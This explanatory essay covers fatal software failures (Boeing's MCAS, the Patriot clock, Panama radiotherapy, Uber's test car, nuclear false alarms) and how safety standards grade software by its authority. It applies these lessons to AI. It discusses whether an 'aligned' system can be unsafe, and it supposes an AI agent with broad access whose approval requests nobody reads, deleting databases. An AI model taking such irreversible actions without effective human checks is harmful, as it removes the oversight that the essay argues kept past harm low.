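The class determined how strict the design requirements would be. The technical review also found that Boeing's analysis included a "hazardous" MCAS failure, whose probability was required to be no more than one in ten million. To meet that limit, Boeing multiplied the probability of the failure by one in a thousand, its estimate of how likely the plane was to be in the relevant part of its range of speeds and maneuvers. This allowed the failure itself to have a probability as high as one in ten thousand. The reviewers said this was not standard industry practice.

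In *Once Again, We Need to Ask*, a comparison of MCAS with the Therac-25, Fleischman and Crawford repeat a newspaper's report that Boeing expected a "hazardous" MCAS failure about once in 223 trillion flight hours. The whole MAX fleet flew 118,000 hours in its first year. Fleischman and Crawford treat the "hazardous" failure as the one that occurred in the crashes, but the NTSB, which read the relevant parts of Boeing's analysis, reports that Boeing classified the failure in the crashes as "major". On either account, Boeing's formal classification was below "catastrophic", the only class that fits what happened.

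### The pilot who reacts in four seconds

A rating of "major" made sense only if pilots responded quickly and correctly. Boeing assumed that they would notice an unwanted movement, counter it with the ordinary controls and follow the procedure for a runaway stabilizer if it continued. FAA guidance permitted these assumptions. The guidance for test flights often allowed a pilot one second to recognize a fault and three more to react, and Boeing assumed that airline pilots would respond in the same four seconds. In that time the stabilizer would move a little over one degree, which a pilot should be able to handle.

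The redesigned MCAS depended much more on the pilot. By the same arithmetic, the original version, moving at 0.27 degrees per second, would have reached its 0.6-degree limit in just over two seconds and stopped by itself, before the assumed pilot had done anything. The delivered version would keep going for another five seconds after the pilot was supposed to step in.

The technical review found no study that supported the four-second figure. The three-second part of it dates back to at least 1968, when crews watched the autopilot constantly. A NASA experiment found that working airline pilots took substantially longer, even when they expected the event. A test pilot who knows which fault is coming is also much better prepared than a crew on a routine flight.

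Boeing had a warning in 2012, when one of its test pilots took more than 10 seconds to respond to an unwanted MCAS activation in a simulator. He found the result "catastrophic" because he could not stop the plane from going too fast. From 2015 on, Boeing repeated this finding in internal documents, alongside a typical reaction time of about four seconds. According to the House Committee, Boeing never told the FAA or the airlines about this finding, and no rule specifically required it to.

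Boeing's engineers also asked the right questions. In December 2015, an employee who did certification work on the FAA's behalf asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. In June 2016, another asked what would happen if the sensor was faulty, and a colleague wrongly answered that MCAS would shut down immediately. The next day, an engineer asked whether repeated activations were a safety issue. A colleague thought not, except that a pilot who kept struggling against MCAS might end up "in a large mistrim". That fairly describes both crashes, the first of which happened more than two years later.

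Democratic staff wrote the House report, and Republicans on the committee called it "partisan", according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*, so its judgments about motives deserve some caution. But this section relies mostly on the emails and test results, which are Boeing's own records.

The pilots who were supposed to react in four seconds did not know that MCAS existed. On March 30, 2016, hours after Boeing's managers approved the more powerful version, the company's chief technical pilot for the 737 asked the FAA for permission to remove MCAS from the crew manual. The FAA official who agreed did not know about the redesign, and the committee could not determine whether the technical pilot did. Boeing employees had decided in 2013 to describe MCAS to outsiders as an addition to an existing trim system because they worried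 that presenting it as new might bring "greater certification and training impact". Boeing told the committee that it had repeatedly informed regulators and customers about MCAS by name and had called it new.

### Three flights

The day before the crash, a Lion Air crew flew the same aircraft with the same fault and landed safely. The newly installed left sensor read about 20 degrees higher than the right one. The captain's stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall, started as the nose lifted and continued for the rest of the flight. The airspeed and altitude displays on the two sides showed different values. When the crew retracted the flaps, MCAS moved the stabilizer for 10 seconds.

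The pilots countered this and several more activations before they noticed that the plane was trimming itself nose-down. The captain cut the power with the cutout switches, turned it back on, saw the problem return almost at once, and cut the power for good. The crew trimmed by hand until they landed. The captain then reported a warning light and the disagreeing speed and altitude readings to an engineer. The aircraft's log entry was incomplete, and nobody corrected the fault, according to *Final Report B38M (PK-LQP) en route northeast of Jakarta Indonesia* (2019) by KNKT, Indonesia's transport safety committee.

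On October 29 another crew flew the plane. The captain had the same stick shaker warning and false speed readings, and MCAS activated once the flaps were retracted. The pilots trimmed the nose back up, but five seconds later MCAS activated again. They extended the flaps for almost two minutes, which prevented MCAS from activating. After they retracted the flaps, MCAS activated more than 20 times in six minutes. The crew countered every activation but did not fully reverse the last few, and the plane dived into the sea.

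After the crash, the FAA ordered an addition to the flight manual that described the effects of a false angle-of-attack reading and told pilots to use the cutout switches and leave them off. The order did not mention MCAS, which Boeing disclosed to the airlines by name a few days later.

Shortly after the Ethiopian flight lifted off, its left sensor jumped to 74.5 degrees, 59.2 degrees above the right one. MCAS pushed the stabilizer down for nine seconds, and the captain reversed only part of the movement. MCAS activated again, and he fully reversed that movement, but the stabilizer was still out of position from the first. The pilots talked about the cutout switches and then apparently used them. This disabled both MCAS and the electric trim, so they had to keep pulling on the column to hold the plane level.

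The only remaining way to move the stabilizer was the hand wheel. According to the technical review, the wheel gets harder to turn the faster the plane is going and the further it is out of trim. That is probably why someone used the electric trim. The flight recorder shows two short nose-up inputs about 32 seconds before impact, so the power must have been back on. Five seconds later, MCAS activated for the last time.

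One of the three crews landed safely. Better flying could have saved the other two planes, and people who blame the pilots can point to the crew that recovered. Fleischman and Crawford mention an article that attributed the crashes to inexperienced pilots at new low-cost airlines. But even the crew that recovered did not respond as Boeing had assumed, since they went through several activations before using the switches. Robert Sumwalt, the chairman of the NTSB, said that neither of the crews that crashed had responded as Boeing and the FAA had expected. He added that the board's report did not analyze the pilots' actions, so it does not clear them either. It does show that none of the three crews gave the immediate, correct response that the safety rating assumed.

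The Indonesian investigators listed nine contributing factors, which Euronews (2019) grouped as design flaws, inadequate training and maintenance problems. *Benang kusut penyebab jatuhnya Lion Air JT 610*, a report by the Indonesian news agency ANTARA, quotes the investigating committee's chairman, Soerjanto Tjahjono, as saying that the accident might not have happened if any one of the nine had been absent. But some factors were harder to remove than others, because sensors will sometimes break, mechanics will sometimes miss things, and crews will differ. The Ethiopian crash involved a different airline and crew, but MCAS responded to the false reading in the same way.

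### The version with more safeguards

Before the 737 MAX, Boeing had built a safer version of MCAS for the KC-46, an air force tanker based on the Boeing 767. The Joint Authorities Technical Review thought the differences between the two versions were reason enough for Boeing to present the MAX's MCAS to the FAA as new. After the crashes, Boeing announced changes that gave the MAX protections similar to the tanker's.

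| | KC-46 tanker | 737 MAX at the time of the crashes | 737 MAX after the redesign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensors | At least two | One at a time | Two, which must agree |
| Activations | Once, without repeating | Again 5 seconds after the pilot's trim input | Once per false reading |
| Strength | Limited | Up to 2.5 degrees each time | Limited to what the pilot can overcome with the column |
| How the pilot overrides it | Pulling back on the column | Trim switches for a time, cutout switches for good | Pulling back on the column |

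The comparison resembles the one between the Therac-20 and the Therac-25, but the evidence is weaker. The Therac-20's blown fuses showed that its protection worked, whereas nobody has reported a tanker whose sensor failed in the same way and whose MCAS stayed harmless. The table still shows that the safeguards were technically possible and that Boeing had thought of them. FAA (2021), the agency's review of the redesigned plane, lists the reliance on a single sensor as the first safety issue and MCAS's repeated commands as the second.

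The sensors had not changed since the previous model of the 737. The certification rules for a modified aircraft focus on what has changed and what the change affects, and nobody had put the sensors in either category. But a false reading could do far more on the MAX, because it could now move the stabilizer.

### Was it a bug?

The MCAS failure was a bug by the broad definition, because Boeing did not want MCAS to push a climbing plane toward the ground, and it did. The sensor's failure was a hardware fault, but the software was designed to act on one sensor and to repeat the action. Boeing's remedy supports this reading, since its announcement said that "software changes" would prevent the conditions of the Lion Air crash from ever happening again.

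The available evidence suggests that MCAS did not have a coding error. The activations on the flight recorders closely fit the intended logic. They occurred with the flaps retracted, lasted nine or ten seconds and started again five seconds after the pilots' trim inputs. The technical review likewise uses MCAS to illustrate "requirements determination and design errors".

However, Boeing also required that MCAS "not interfere with dive recovery" and not have any "objectionable interaction" with the pilot's flying. The House Committee concluded that MCAS violated both requirements in the crashes. On this view, the software did not meet its specification, so someone could call the failure a coding error.

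That would stretch the term too far. The detailed rules required MCAS to push the nose down whenever one reading was high, and the general rules required it never to get in the pilot's way. When the reading was false, no program could satisfy both. Someone had to decide what MCAS should do when its sensor might be wrong, but Boeing's requirements didn't cover that case. This is a requirements flaw, because the specification contradicted itself in a situation its makers had not thought through.

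Fleischman and Crawford ask why the programmers did not object. They argue that anyone ordered to write code for a dangerous maneuver, based on "a single, fragile and easily compromised sensor", has a duty to question the order. They concede that the programmers may not have known how MCAS got its data, in which case more of the blame belongs to the engineers who wrote the specification. This duty is a reasonable rule for a profession, but Boeing's emails suggest that it would not have been enough. People at Boeing did ask about the single sensor and repeated activation, but the design did not change. The chief project engineer approved MCAS without knowing about either.

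The MAX also had a more clear-cut software fault. Boeing intended every MAX to show an "AOA DISAGREE" message when the two angle-of-attack sensors gave different readings, but the message did not work on planes whose owners had not bought an optional angle-of-attack gauge. This was a coding error in the strict sense, because the display software did not meet Boeing's requirements.

A working angle-of-attack message would not have stopped MCAS, since it had no connection to the stabilizer, but it might have helped indirectly. The captain of the earlier Lion Air flight reported symptoms that did not identify the faulty part, and the message would have pointed the mechanics to the sensor. A programmer would most readily call the missing message a bug, but the fault that could fly the plane into the ground was in MCAS, which followed its detailed rules.

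### An aligned system that killed?

In 2026, people who work on AI safety brought MCAS into a debate about whether an aligned AI would be safe. A common definition in their field calls an AI aligned if it is trying to do what people want. Many people assume that such an AI would also be safe, since nobody wants it to hurt anyone. MCAS is offered as a counterexample. It was designed to keep the plane's handling familiar and its nose from rising too high. It acted to do exactly that, but on false information, and 346 people died. If the counterexample holds, solving alignment would not be enough to make AI safe.

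The obvious objection is that MCAS was not an AI. Defenders of the argument answer that an engineer could have built the same function with a neural network, and that the example concerns aligned systems in general. One critic doubted that anyone would trust a neural network with such a task, but that doubt concerns current engineering habits and does not affect the argument's logic.

Another objection is that the system that crashed was the whole aircraft, including the sensor, and the aircraft plainly did not do what its designers wanted. Defenders accept this but reply that an aligned AI may also become part of a larger system that feeds it bad data, and people can still die.

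A harder objection is that MCAS itself was not aligned, because its designers would have wanted it to ignore a broken sensor and it didn't. The reply is that this changes the definition of "aligned" from *trying* to do what people want to actually doing it, which is close to the meaning of "safe". But a defender who insists on "trying" also has a problem, because MCAS compared a number with a threshold and moved a motor. It had no representation of what Boeing wanted, so it could not have tried to serve or thwart anyone. A critic observed that a car would count as aligned by this standard, and everyone already knows that cars kill people.

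Much of this disagreement is about what counts as misalignment. One participant proposed separating a system with aligned intentions from one competent enough to have aligned consequences. A well-meaning city council, in the participant's example, also needs competence to solve a housing problem. The distinction is useful for AI agents, which can at least represent a goal, but only the part about competence applies to MCAS. If misalignment means acting against what the developer intends, as Narayanan and Kapoor use the word, then an AI that behaved like MCAS would be misaligned because of a requirements flaw.

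The argument is wrong that the crashes were close to bad luck, with MCAS facing an unlikely situation and its designers not really to blame. This error matters more than the definition. A broken sensor was not unusual. The House Committee cites a CNN report that the FAA had received 216 warnings about this type of sensor, and two MAX aircraft got false readings that led to crashes within five months. Boeing's engineers had asked in writing about a sensor failure, and Boeing's tanker had protection against one.

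Software that has a sensible purpose and works as specified can still kill everyone on board if one bad input can trigger it and the people in charge cannot overrule it in time. This practical conclusion does not depend on any claim about what MCAS was trying to do.

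## How many people has software killed, and how bad has the worst case been?

Nobody keeps an official worldwide count of the people software has killed. The best-known attempt is in *Knowing Machines*, a book of essays by the sociologist Donald MacKenzie that includes a version of his 1994 paper. He counted 1,075 deaths through the end of 1992, plus an uncertain number of cancer patients at one English hospital, in the "tens" rather than hundreds. He attributed only 30 of the deaths to software error.

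MacKenzie went through every issue of *Software Engineering Notes*, a newsletter in which the computer scientist Peter Neumann had been collecting reports of computer failures since 1976. For each apparent death, he looked for an official inquiry or an independent investigation. He included a case if the computer was causally important to the accident, even if other things contributed, but excluded weapons that killed people as intended. He usually kept cases with poor evidence and labeled them as such. Neumann's reports came mostly from the English-language press and were uneven. He marks a few entries "bogus???" in his index, *Illustrative Risks to the Public*.

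MacKenzie gives his total for computer-related deaths as 1,100 plus or minus 1,000. A strict definition could reduce it to about 100, and unreported accidents could roughly double it. He suspected that most of the missing deaths were in factories, where automated machines kill workers one at a time and employers prefer to avoid publicity.

Of the 1,075 deaths, 48 had physical causes, almost all radio interference with electronics. Software errors caused 30, two on the Therac-25 and 28 in a missile attack described below. MacKenzie could not classify nine. The remaining 988, and the hospital's "tens", came from what he calls problems in human-computer interaction. Three air disasters account for 816 of the 988. The largest was in 1988, when the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner carrying 290 people. The ship's computer correctly tracked the airliner as climbing, but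 the crew believed it was descending toward them.

Thirty deaths is too low a count for software faults in the broad sense. In 1992 an Airbus A320 flew into a mountain near Strasbourg, killing 87 people. Investigators thought the pilots had probably meant to descend at an angle of 3.3 degrees but selected 3,300 feet per minute instead, which is far steeper. The cockpit showed both settings as two-digit numbers. A display that makes this mistake easy is a bug, since nobody at Airbus wanted it to mislead pilots, but MacKenzie counts the crash under human-computer interaction. The total of 1,075, however, includes many deaths that few people would blame on software.

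Later lists have the same difficulty. One from the trade magazine Baseline includes two air crashes, in 1995 and 1997, that killed 384 people in total. In one, a jury found the maker of the flight-management system 17% responsible. In the other, a software problem had impaired a radar that could have prevented the crash. A newer dataset, *Software-Related Fatal Failures*, again uses reports from Neumann's forum and records the probable main cause of each case and the quality of the evidence. Its creators offer it as a starting point for others to correct and extend.

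The two MCAS crashes killed 346 people, more than eleven times as many as MacKenzie counted in his whole category of software errors. They appear to be the worst result so far of a single software fault.

MCAS also fits a pattern that Leveson reported in 2017, after thirty years of investigating accidents and reading accident reports. She writes that almost all accidents involving software came from flawed requirements rather than coding errors, but complains that nearly all standards for safety-critical software concentrate on checking that the program meets its requirements.

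Leveson gives no count to support "almost all", and the claim is hard to test. After an accident, someone can nearly always name a requirement that would have prevented it, so more accidents tend to be blamed on requirements in hindsight. MacKenzie's figures don't settle the matter either, because he doesn't count requirements flaws separately. Both of his cases of software error were coding errors, and any requirements flaws are included among the human-computer problems. But he attributes few deaths to coding errors, which is consistent with Leveson's view.

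### The Patriot's clock

On February 25, 1991, during the Gulf War, an Iraqi Scud missile hit an American barracks near Dhahran, Saudi Arabia. It killed 28 soldiers and wounded 97, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Computer Blamed for Patriot Failure*. A nearby battery of Patriot defensive missiles never fired. GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), a report by the audit office of the US Congress, traces the failure to how the battery's computer handled time.

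Once a Patriot's radar detected an object, the computer predicted where the object would be next and processed only the echoes from a small area, called the range gate, around that point. The prediction depended on the object's speed and the time of the last sighting. The computer's clock counted tenths of a second in whole numbers, and the program multiplied the count by one tenth to get seconds. But one tenth can't be written exactly in binary, just as one third can't be written exactly in decimals. The computer kept 24 binary digits and cut off the rest, so its value for one tenth was too small by about 0.000000095.

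The error grew with every tick. In 100 hours the clock ticked 3.6 million times, and 3,600,000 × 0.000000095 is about 0.34 seconds. A Scud travels hundreds of meters in that time. GAO calculated the effect for different running times:

| Hours of continuous operation | Clock error (seconds) | Shift of the range gate (meters) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
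| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

In Israeli data, the range gate had shifted by 20% after eight hours. The Patriot could not track a Scud once the shift reached 50%, which would take about 20 hours. The battery at Dhahran had been running for more than 100 hours, so at that rate its range gate was off by about 250%. GAO's distances imply a Scud flying at 2,000 meters per second, somewhat faster than the Mach 5 it gives elsewhere. At Mach 5, the shift would have been about 575 meters, still about four times the limit for tracking.

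The rounding would have done little harm if the program had used it consistently. The prediction depends on the difference between two times, and if both are slow by nearly the same amount, the errors almost cancel. MacKenzie explains that programmers had added a more accurate conversion so that the Patriot, originally an anti-aircraft weapon, could hit faster missiles. In doing so, they introduced a coding error. They forgot to call the new routine in one place, so the program combined accurate times with inaccurate ones.

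The error was dangerous only because the battery ran for so long. The Patriot's designers had expected it to move often and operate for a few hours at a time. Switching it off and on again took 60 to 90 seconds and reset the clock to zero. Four days before the attack, the Army office responsible for the Patriot warned users about "very long run times" but did not specify how long was too long. The corrected software reached Dhahran the day after the attack.

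Working software might not have saved the 28 soldiers. The Army's project manager claimed that Patriots had succeeded against 70% of the Scuds, but GAO's *Operation Desert Storm* (1992) found that the main documents he cited did not support this. The bug took away a chance of interception, and nobody knows how good that chance was. Unlike MCAS, the Patriot's software did nothing dangerous itself, and people died because they were relying on it to act and it didn't.

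### A shortcut in Panama

The software that overdosed 28 cancer patients at Panama's National Oncology Institute was a planning program that calculated how long each treatment should last. It could not turn on a radiation beam itself, so staff gave the treatments on a separate machine.

Doctors at the institute placed metal blocks in the beam to shield healthy tissue, and the physicists traced the outline of each block into the program. The program accepted at most four blocks when it calculated how the dose would spread through the body, but one doctor wanted five. The International Atomic Energy Agency's *Investigation of an Accidental Exposure of Radiotherapy Patients in Panama* (2001) reports that in August 2000 the physicists got around the limit by tracing all the blocks as if they were one, with one loop around the inner edges and another around the outer edges.

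The program calculated the correct treatment time if the two loops ran in opposite directions, but about twice the correct time if both ran in the same direction. It gave no warning in the second case, and its diagram looked the same as for a correct entry. The manual did not explain clearly how to trace the blocks.

In November, doctors noticed that some patients had unusually long-lasting diarrhea. The physicists rechecked the charts but found nothing wrong because they assumed the computer's treatment times were correct. They did not find the error until March 2001. A hand calculation would have exposed it on the first day, as would measuring the radiation dose in a tank of water.

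When the IAEA's team visited in May 2001, eight of the 28 patients had died, at least five of them probably from radiation. Those five are the deaths in Baseline's list. But radiation injuries can take years to kill. *Overexposure of radiation therapy patients in Panama* (Borrás, 2006) reports that 23 of the patients had died by September 2005, at least 18 of them from radiation. A court sentenced two of the physicists to four years in prison, and they appealed.

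The fault looks like a requirements flaw, since the program seems to have had no rule for handling outlines of this kind other than accepting them. The program only produced a number for trained people to use, so it had very little formal authority. But nobody checked the number before the beam came on, and the program killed several times as many people as the Therac-25, which controlled its own beam.

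### A test car in Arizona

On the night of March 18, 2018, a self-driving test car belonging to the ride-hailing company Uber killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. A human operator sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. The NTSB reconstructed what the car's software did:

- 5.6 seconds before impact, the radar detected the woman, and the software classified her as a vehicle.
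- Over the next four seconds, it changed its classification repeatedly between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other", an unknown object.
- 1.2 seconds before impact, it classified her as a bicycle in the car's path and recognized an emergency.
- For the next second, it deliberately held back from braking.
- 0.2 seconds before impact, it sounded an alarm and began a plan to slow down gradually.

The car hit her at 39 mph. It had detected her from more than 100 meters away and could have stopped in roughly 40 meters, even under Uber's limits on automatic braking.

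Programs that sort camera and laser readings into bicycles and pedestrians generally learn to do so from examples rather than from hand-written rules for each object. Such a program will sometimes switch between classifications of an odd shape in the dark. Ordinary design decisions made this deadly. Each time the classification changed, the software discarded the object's earlier positions, so it often treated a woman walking steadily across the road as if she were standing still. The design also made no allowance for people crossing away from a crosswalk.

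The one-second delay was also deliberate. Uber's engineers worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently, so they gave the software time to check and the operator time to act. If full braking could no longer prevent a collision, the software was designed not to brake hard just to reduce the impact. The software behaved as designed, so this case also supports Leveson's view.

Uber had also removed two safeguards. Its system switched off the Volvo's own automatic braking whenever it was driving the car, partly because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other. In simulations Volvo ran after the crash, its braking system avoided the woman in 17 of 20 variations and slowed the car to below 10 mph in the other three. Volvo assumed perfectly working sensors, so the real result might have been worse. Uber had also earlier cut the crew of each test car from two operators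 to one.

The NTSB named the operator's inattention as the probable cause. She had been streaming a television show on her phone and looked down for about five of the last six seconds before the crash. Uber's poor safety culture contributed, as did the pedestrian's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs. The operator's job was to catch the software's mistakes, and she would have had none to catch if it had braked, so the death arguably belongs in a count of software deaths, even though the official finding could be cited to exclude it.

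### Missile warnings that killed nobody

On November 9, 1979, screens at American command posts showed a large Soviet missile attack. Data from a simulated attack had somehow got into the live warning system. Fighter planes took off, but officers checked the satellites and radars directly, saw no missiles and called off the alert within minutes.

The following June, the warning displays showed two missiles, then 220. A failed chip in a communications computer was replacing zeros with twos, and the system did not check its messages for such errors. Bomber crews started their engines before officers established that the radars and satellites had detected nothing. The same thing happened three days later.

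On September 26, 1983, a new Soviet satellite system reported five incoming American missiles. The satellites had detected sunlight reflected from high clouds, which the software misidentified as rocket engines. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, thought a real first strike would involve far more than five missiles, and he reported a false alarm.

Only the Soviet false alarm was mainly a software fault, specifically a flaw in the requirements. The 1980 alarm began with a hardware fault, and the 1979 alarm seems to have come from how people ran a test. In each case, a computer system issued a warning that nuclear war had begun but could not act on it, so officers could check the warning against other instruments or common sense before anyone launched a weapon.

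These incidents killed no one, so a death count doesn't distinguish them from a trivial bug such as a misprinted receipt. But they were among the most severe faults on record, because they could have killed more people than all the other accidents in this section combined if the computers had been able to launch missiles without human approval.

### Why have so few people died?

The overall numbers support the view that bugs are a modest danger. Even MacKenzie's upper estimate, about 2,000 deaths worldwide up to 1992, is less than half the number killed on British roads in 1992 alone. Computers also save lives, for instance by warning pilots about to fly into a hillside. The ILO Encyclopaedia (2011) points out that most computer failures injure nobody and that only those of general interest become public. The Patriot, Panama and Uber cases are well known because people died, so they don't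 show how often a bug kills.

Aviation provides the best evidence for this view, because regulators have to approve the software in airliners and investigators examine crashes closely. The blog Shape of Code describes a search for the word "software" in American aviation accident reports from 2000 to August 2005. It found 44 reports, none of which attributed the accident to a software fault. In *A Fire Code for Software?* (2018), a discussion on a mailing list for safety engineers, Derek Jones wrote that safety-related software has "a (lack of) dead body problem". Another engineer replied that there are bodies, but people may not have attributed them to software.

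The reply has some merit. A broken bolt often survives a crash for investigators to find, but a software error usually leaves no physical trace, and MacKenzie suspected that official reports miss some software errors for this reason. At first, nobody blamed the Therac-25's software for its overdoses. Prokop (2023), a NASA specialist, notes that very little literature describes how software errors arise in flight control and similar systems. Missing cases could change the count by hundreds or perhaps thousands. But there is no known software disaster with tens of thousands of victims, and it is hard to believe that everyone has overlooked one.

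MacKenzie found the low number of deaths puzzling because software seemed so unreliable. He cites David Benson, a computer science professor who challenged colleagues to name a real-time system that had worked adequately the first time people other than its developers used it for real. They proposed only one, and it was controversial. MacKenzie attributes the low number of deaths to engineers' caution. They expected computers to fail, so they were slow to put them in charge of anything dangerous, and when they did, they added hardware interlocks and backup systems. In his view, the belief that computers were dangerous made them fairly safe, which he calls a self-negating prophecy.

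If he is right, software's good safety record reflects its safeguards as well as the software itself. The Therac-20 contributed to that record because its software errors blew fuses instead of overdosing patients, and so did every buggy program whose output a careful person checked. The record shows that people can use faulty software safely for a long time with such safeguards, but not how the same software would have behaved without them.

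The number of deaths also depends on how many people each failure can reach and how often it happens before someone stops it. The Therac-25 and the Panamanian program each harmed one patient at a time, and the Panamanian error went on for months. MCAS could kill everyone on a plane, and authorities grounded the fleet after the second crash. None of these programs could have killed a hundred thousand people, however bad its code was. Software has hardly ever been in a position to cause a disaster that large, so we can't infer much from the absence of one about how software would perform if it could.

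A software failure can affect many people and kill few of them. In 2003 a software failure contributed to a power cut across the northeastern United States and Canada, and Baseline lists three deaths. Most people can survive a day without electricity, and engineers can restart a power grid. Other systems can do damage that nobody can reverse, for example by launching a missile.

The three famous missile alarms are thin evidence that human checks are reliable, since a check that failed half the time would still work three times in a row one time in eight. An optimist about AI could still reasonably take the alarms as good news, because both superpowers left the decision to launch to people when the stakes were highest. Narayanan and Kapoor expect organizations to show similar caution with AI.

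AECL, Boeing and Uber were less cautious, and each left out or switched off a safeguard. MacKenzie worried in the 1990s that a good safety record would make people less cautious, because they stop checking a system they believe is safe. He also thought past accidents were a poor guide to the future, since computers were becoming more complex and people were trusting them with more dangerous work. If an AI agent had broad access to a company's computers and nobody read its requests for approval, it would lack much of the protection that kept earlier death counts low.

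## How do engineers grade a software error by the software's authority?

Engineers who certify dangerous machines grade the software before anyone has found a bug in it. The grade depends on the worst accident the software could contribute to and on who or what could prevent that accident, so calling a possible fault "only software" doesn't lower the grade.

The US military grades software errors by the software's authority using a table in the Department of Defense's *MIL-STD-882E System Safety* (2012), a standard that covers military equipment of every kind. The department amended the standard in September 2023. Hales (2023), in *Department of Defense Joint System Safety Standards Working Group Status*, lists new language about harm to civilians and some minor edits, but no change to the software tables. In May 2026, the Department of the Air Force (2026) reprinted the table in the safety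 rules for one of its test centers, with letters in place of some of the numbers.

### The military's matrix

For hardware, the standard combines the severity of an accident with its probability. An engineer who wants to know how often a valve will stick can look up how often similar valves have stuck. Software offers no such help. The Department of Defense calls the failure probability of a single software function "difficult at best" to determine and says that it "cannot be based on historical data". Programmers usually write software for one particular use, so there is no large stock of identical parts with a known failure rate. The standard therefore replaces probability with the degree of control that the software has over the hardware. It has five software control categories:

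| Category | What the software can do |
|---|---|
| 1. Autonomous | It controls dangerous hardware, and nothing can reliably detect a fault and step in before an accident |
| 2. Semi-autonomous | It controls dangerous hardware, but independent safety mechanisms have time to step in. Or it displays information on which an operator must act immediately |
| 3. Redundant fault tolerant | It issues commands that a person or another device must complete, or supplies information for critical decisions. Several independent safeguards cover each hazard |
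| 4. Influential | It supplies safety information that operators use, but they don't have to act on it to avoid an accident |
| 5. No safety impact | It controls nothing dangerous and supplies no safety information |

Engineers categorize a software function according to the system around it, so the same code can belong to different categories in different machines. The Therac-25's software would fall into category 1 for matching the beam to the turntable, because nothing independent of the software could stop a mistake. The same job would have been in category 2 or 3 on the Therac-20, which had protective circuits. The standard also calls for engineers to reassess old software when they add it to a larger set of connected systems.

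Severity has four classes. A "catastrophic" accident involves a death, a permanent total disability, irreversible and significant environmental damage, or a loss of at least $10 million. A "critical" one might leave someone with a permanent partial disability, put three people in the hospital, or cost at least $1 million. "Marginal" covers injuries that make someone miss at least a day of work and losses of at least $100,000. Anything smaller is "negligible".

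The matrix combines the two scales into a criticality index from 1 to 5, with 1 demanding the most work:

| Control category | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Autonomous | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 2. Semi-autonomous | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 3. Redundant fault tolerant | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 4. Influential | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 5. No safety impact | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

At index 1, engineers must analyze the software's requirements, architecture, design and code, and test its safety in depth. At index 2 they can skip the code analysis, and at index 3 they can also skip the design analysis. Index 4 requires only safety-specific testing. Index 5 requires nothing more once safety engineers have confirmed that the software plays no part in safety.

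Neither authority nor severity is enough by itself to put software in the strictest index. Index 3 covers both an autonomous function that could at worst make someone miss a few days of work and a function that only informs an operator about something deadly. When someone could die, moving from category 1 to category 2 doesn't change the required work, and the index rises only with redundant safeguards. As the index rises, code analysis is the first task dropped, while requirements analysis is still required at index 3. That order makes sense if Leveson is right that most software accidents start with flawed requirements.

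A project can skip the work, but it has to record the gap as a risk. If engineers haven't finished the analysis for an index 1 function, the program manager must either fund it or ask for formal acceptance of a "high" risk. Software with that much authority thus counts as dangerous until someone has examined it, whereas people who find the word "bug" reassuring usually presume that software is safe until someone shows otherwise.

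The matrix's top severity class begins at a single death, so it can't distinguish a Therac-25 from an airliner or a missile launch. The matrix also relies on an accurate description of who checks the software. An engineer who took the physicists' checks in Panama for granted would have classified the planning program as safer than it was. Software can also hurt people by failing to act, as at Dhahran. The military standard counts a failure to operate as a hazard, and NASA considers how much people depend on a system when it classifies its software.

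The scheme is even harder to apply to AI. Mutuel (2024), in *Adapted Risk Assessment for Safety Certification of AI-Enabled Mission Software Applications*, described how a US Army safety office was adapting its criteria for severity and control to AI. The office distinguished AI decisions that a person can override from those that nobody can, and expected to be asked to approve only the first kind. DeLuca and Vega (2024) reported in *MIL-STD-882E* that by October 2024 a Pentagon working group had found 62 gaps in the standard as a whole, and that a full revision was possible.

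The idea of a "function" may be the hardest part to adapt to AI agents. An engineer can list a braking controller's functions and work out what happens if each one goes wrong. An AI agent with command-line access has no such list, because it can run almost any program on the machine. The practical substitute is to grade the agent's access by the worst command its passwords and permissions would allow.

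### Aircraft and cars

Regulators accept the standard DO-178C as a way to certify the software in airliners. Its five levels are based on the worst failure the software could cause or contribute to. Level A is for catastrophic failures, B for hazardous ones, C for major ones and D for minor ones. Level E is for software with no effect on safety. Level A software must meet 71 objectives, level D software 26, and level E software none. At level A, the tests must show that each condition in a decision can change the decision's outcome by itself.

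DO-178C has no separate scale for authority. Instead, engineers consider whether the crew could cope with a failure when they classify its severity, before the software level is set. An optimistic assumption about pilots therefore lowers both the severity and the level. Boeing rated an unwanted MCAS activation "major", which corresponds to level C. A rating of "catastrophic" would have meant level A. But a higher level might not have prevented the crashes, because DO-178C mostly covers whether a program meets its requirements, and MCAS largely did.

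Under ISO 26262, the car industry's standard, engineers score each hazard separately for severity (up to 3), exposure (up to 4) and controllability (up to 3). Exposure is how often the car is in a situation where the fault would be dangerous. Controllability is how well drivers or other road users could avoid the harm. The worst controllability score, 3, means that fewer than 90% of them could usually avoid it.

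The scores determine a safety level from A to D, with D the strictest, the reverse of the aviation order. Software that could wrench the steering wheel at highway speed would typically get the worst score on all three scales, and so level D. If the same error were in a car whose steering motor was too weak to overpower the driver, and at least 99% of drivers could hold the car in its lane, controllability would improve from 3 to 1 and the level would drop to B.

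*Leveraging ISO 26262-2018 to Support MIL-STD-882E Compliance* (2025) proposes using the car standard in military projects too, and points out that the military standard gives little detail on which countermeasures suit which level of risk. But a controllability score is only as accurate as its assumptions about the driver. A driver who is watching a show on a phone, as Uber's operator was in Arizona, has very little control over the car.

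### What a missing check costs

A small formula shows why engineers care so much about who can stop a fault:

**expected harm = number of actions × chance that an action is wrong × chance that nothing stops it × loss if it goes through**

The number of actions has to cover some period, such as a year. Under the Air Force test center's rules, a hazard's probability likewise means nothing without a stated period of exposure.

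Suppose a company uses an AI agent to find databases that nobody needs anymore, so that it can delete them. All the numbers here are illustrative. The agent picks 10,000 databases a year and is wrong about 1% of them, which makes 100 mistakes. Each database that the company loses for good costs it $50,000. The same agent could work in four positions:

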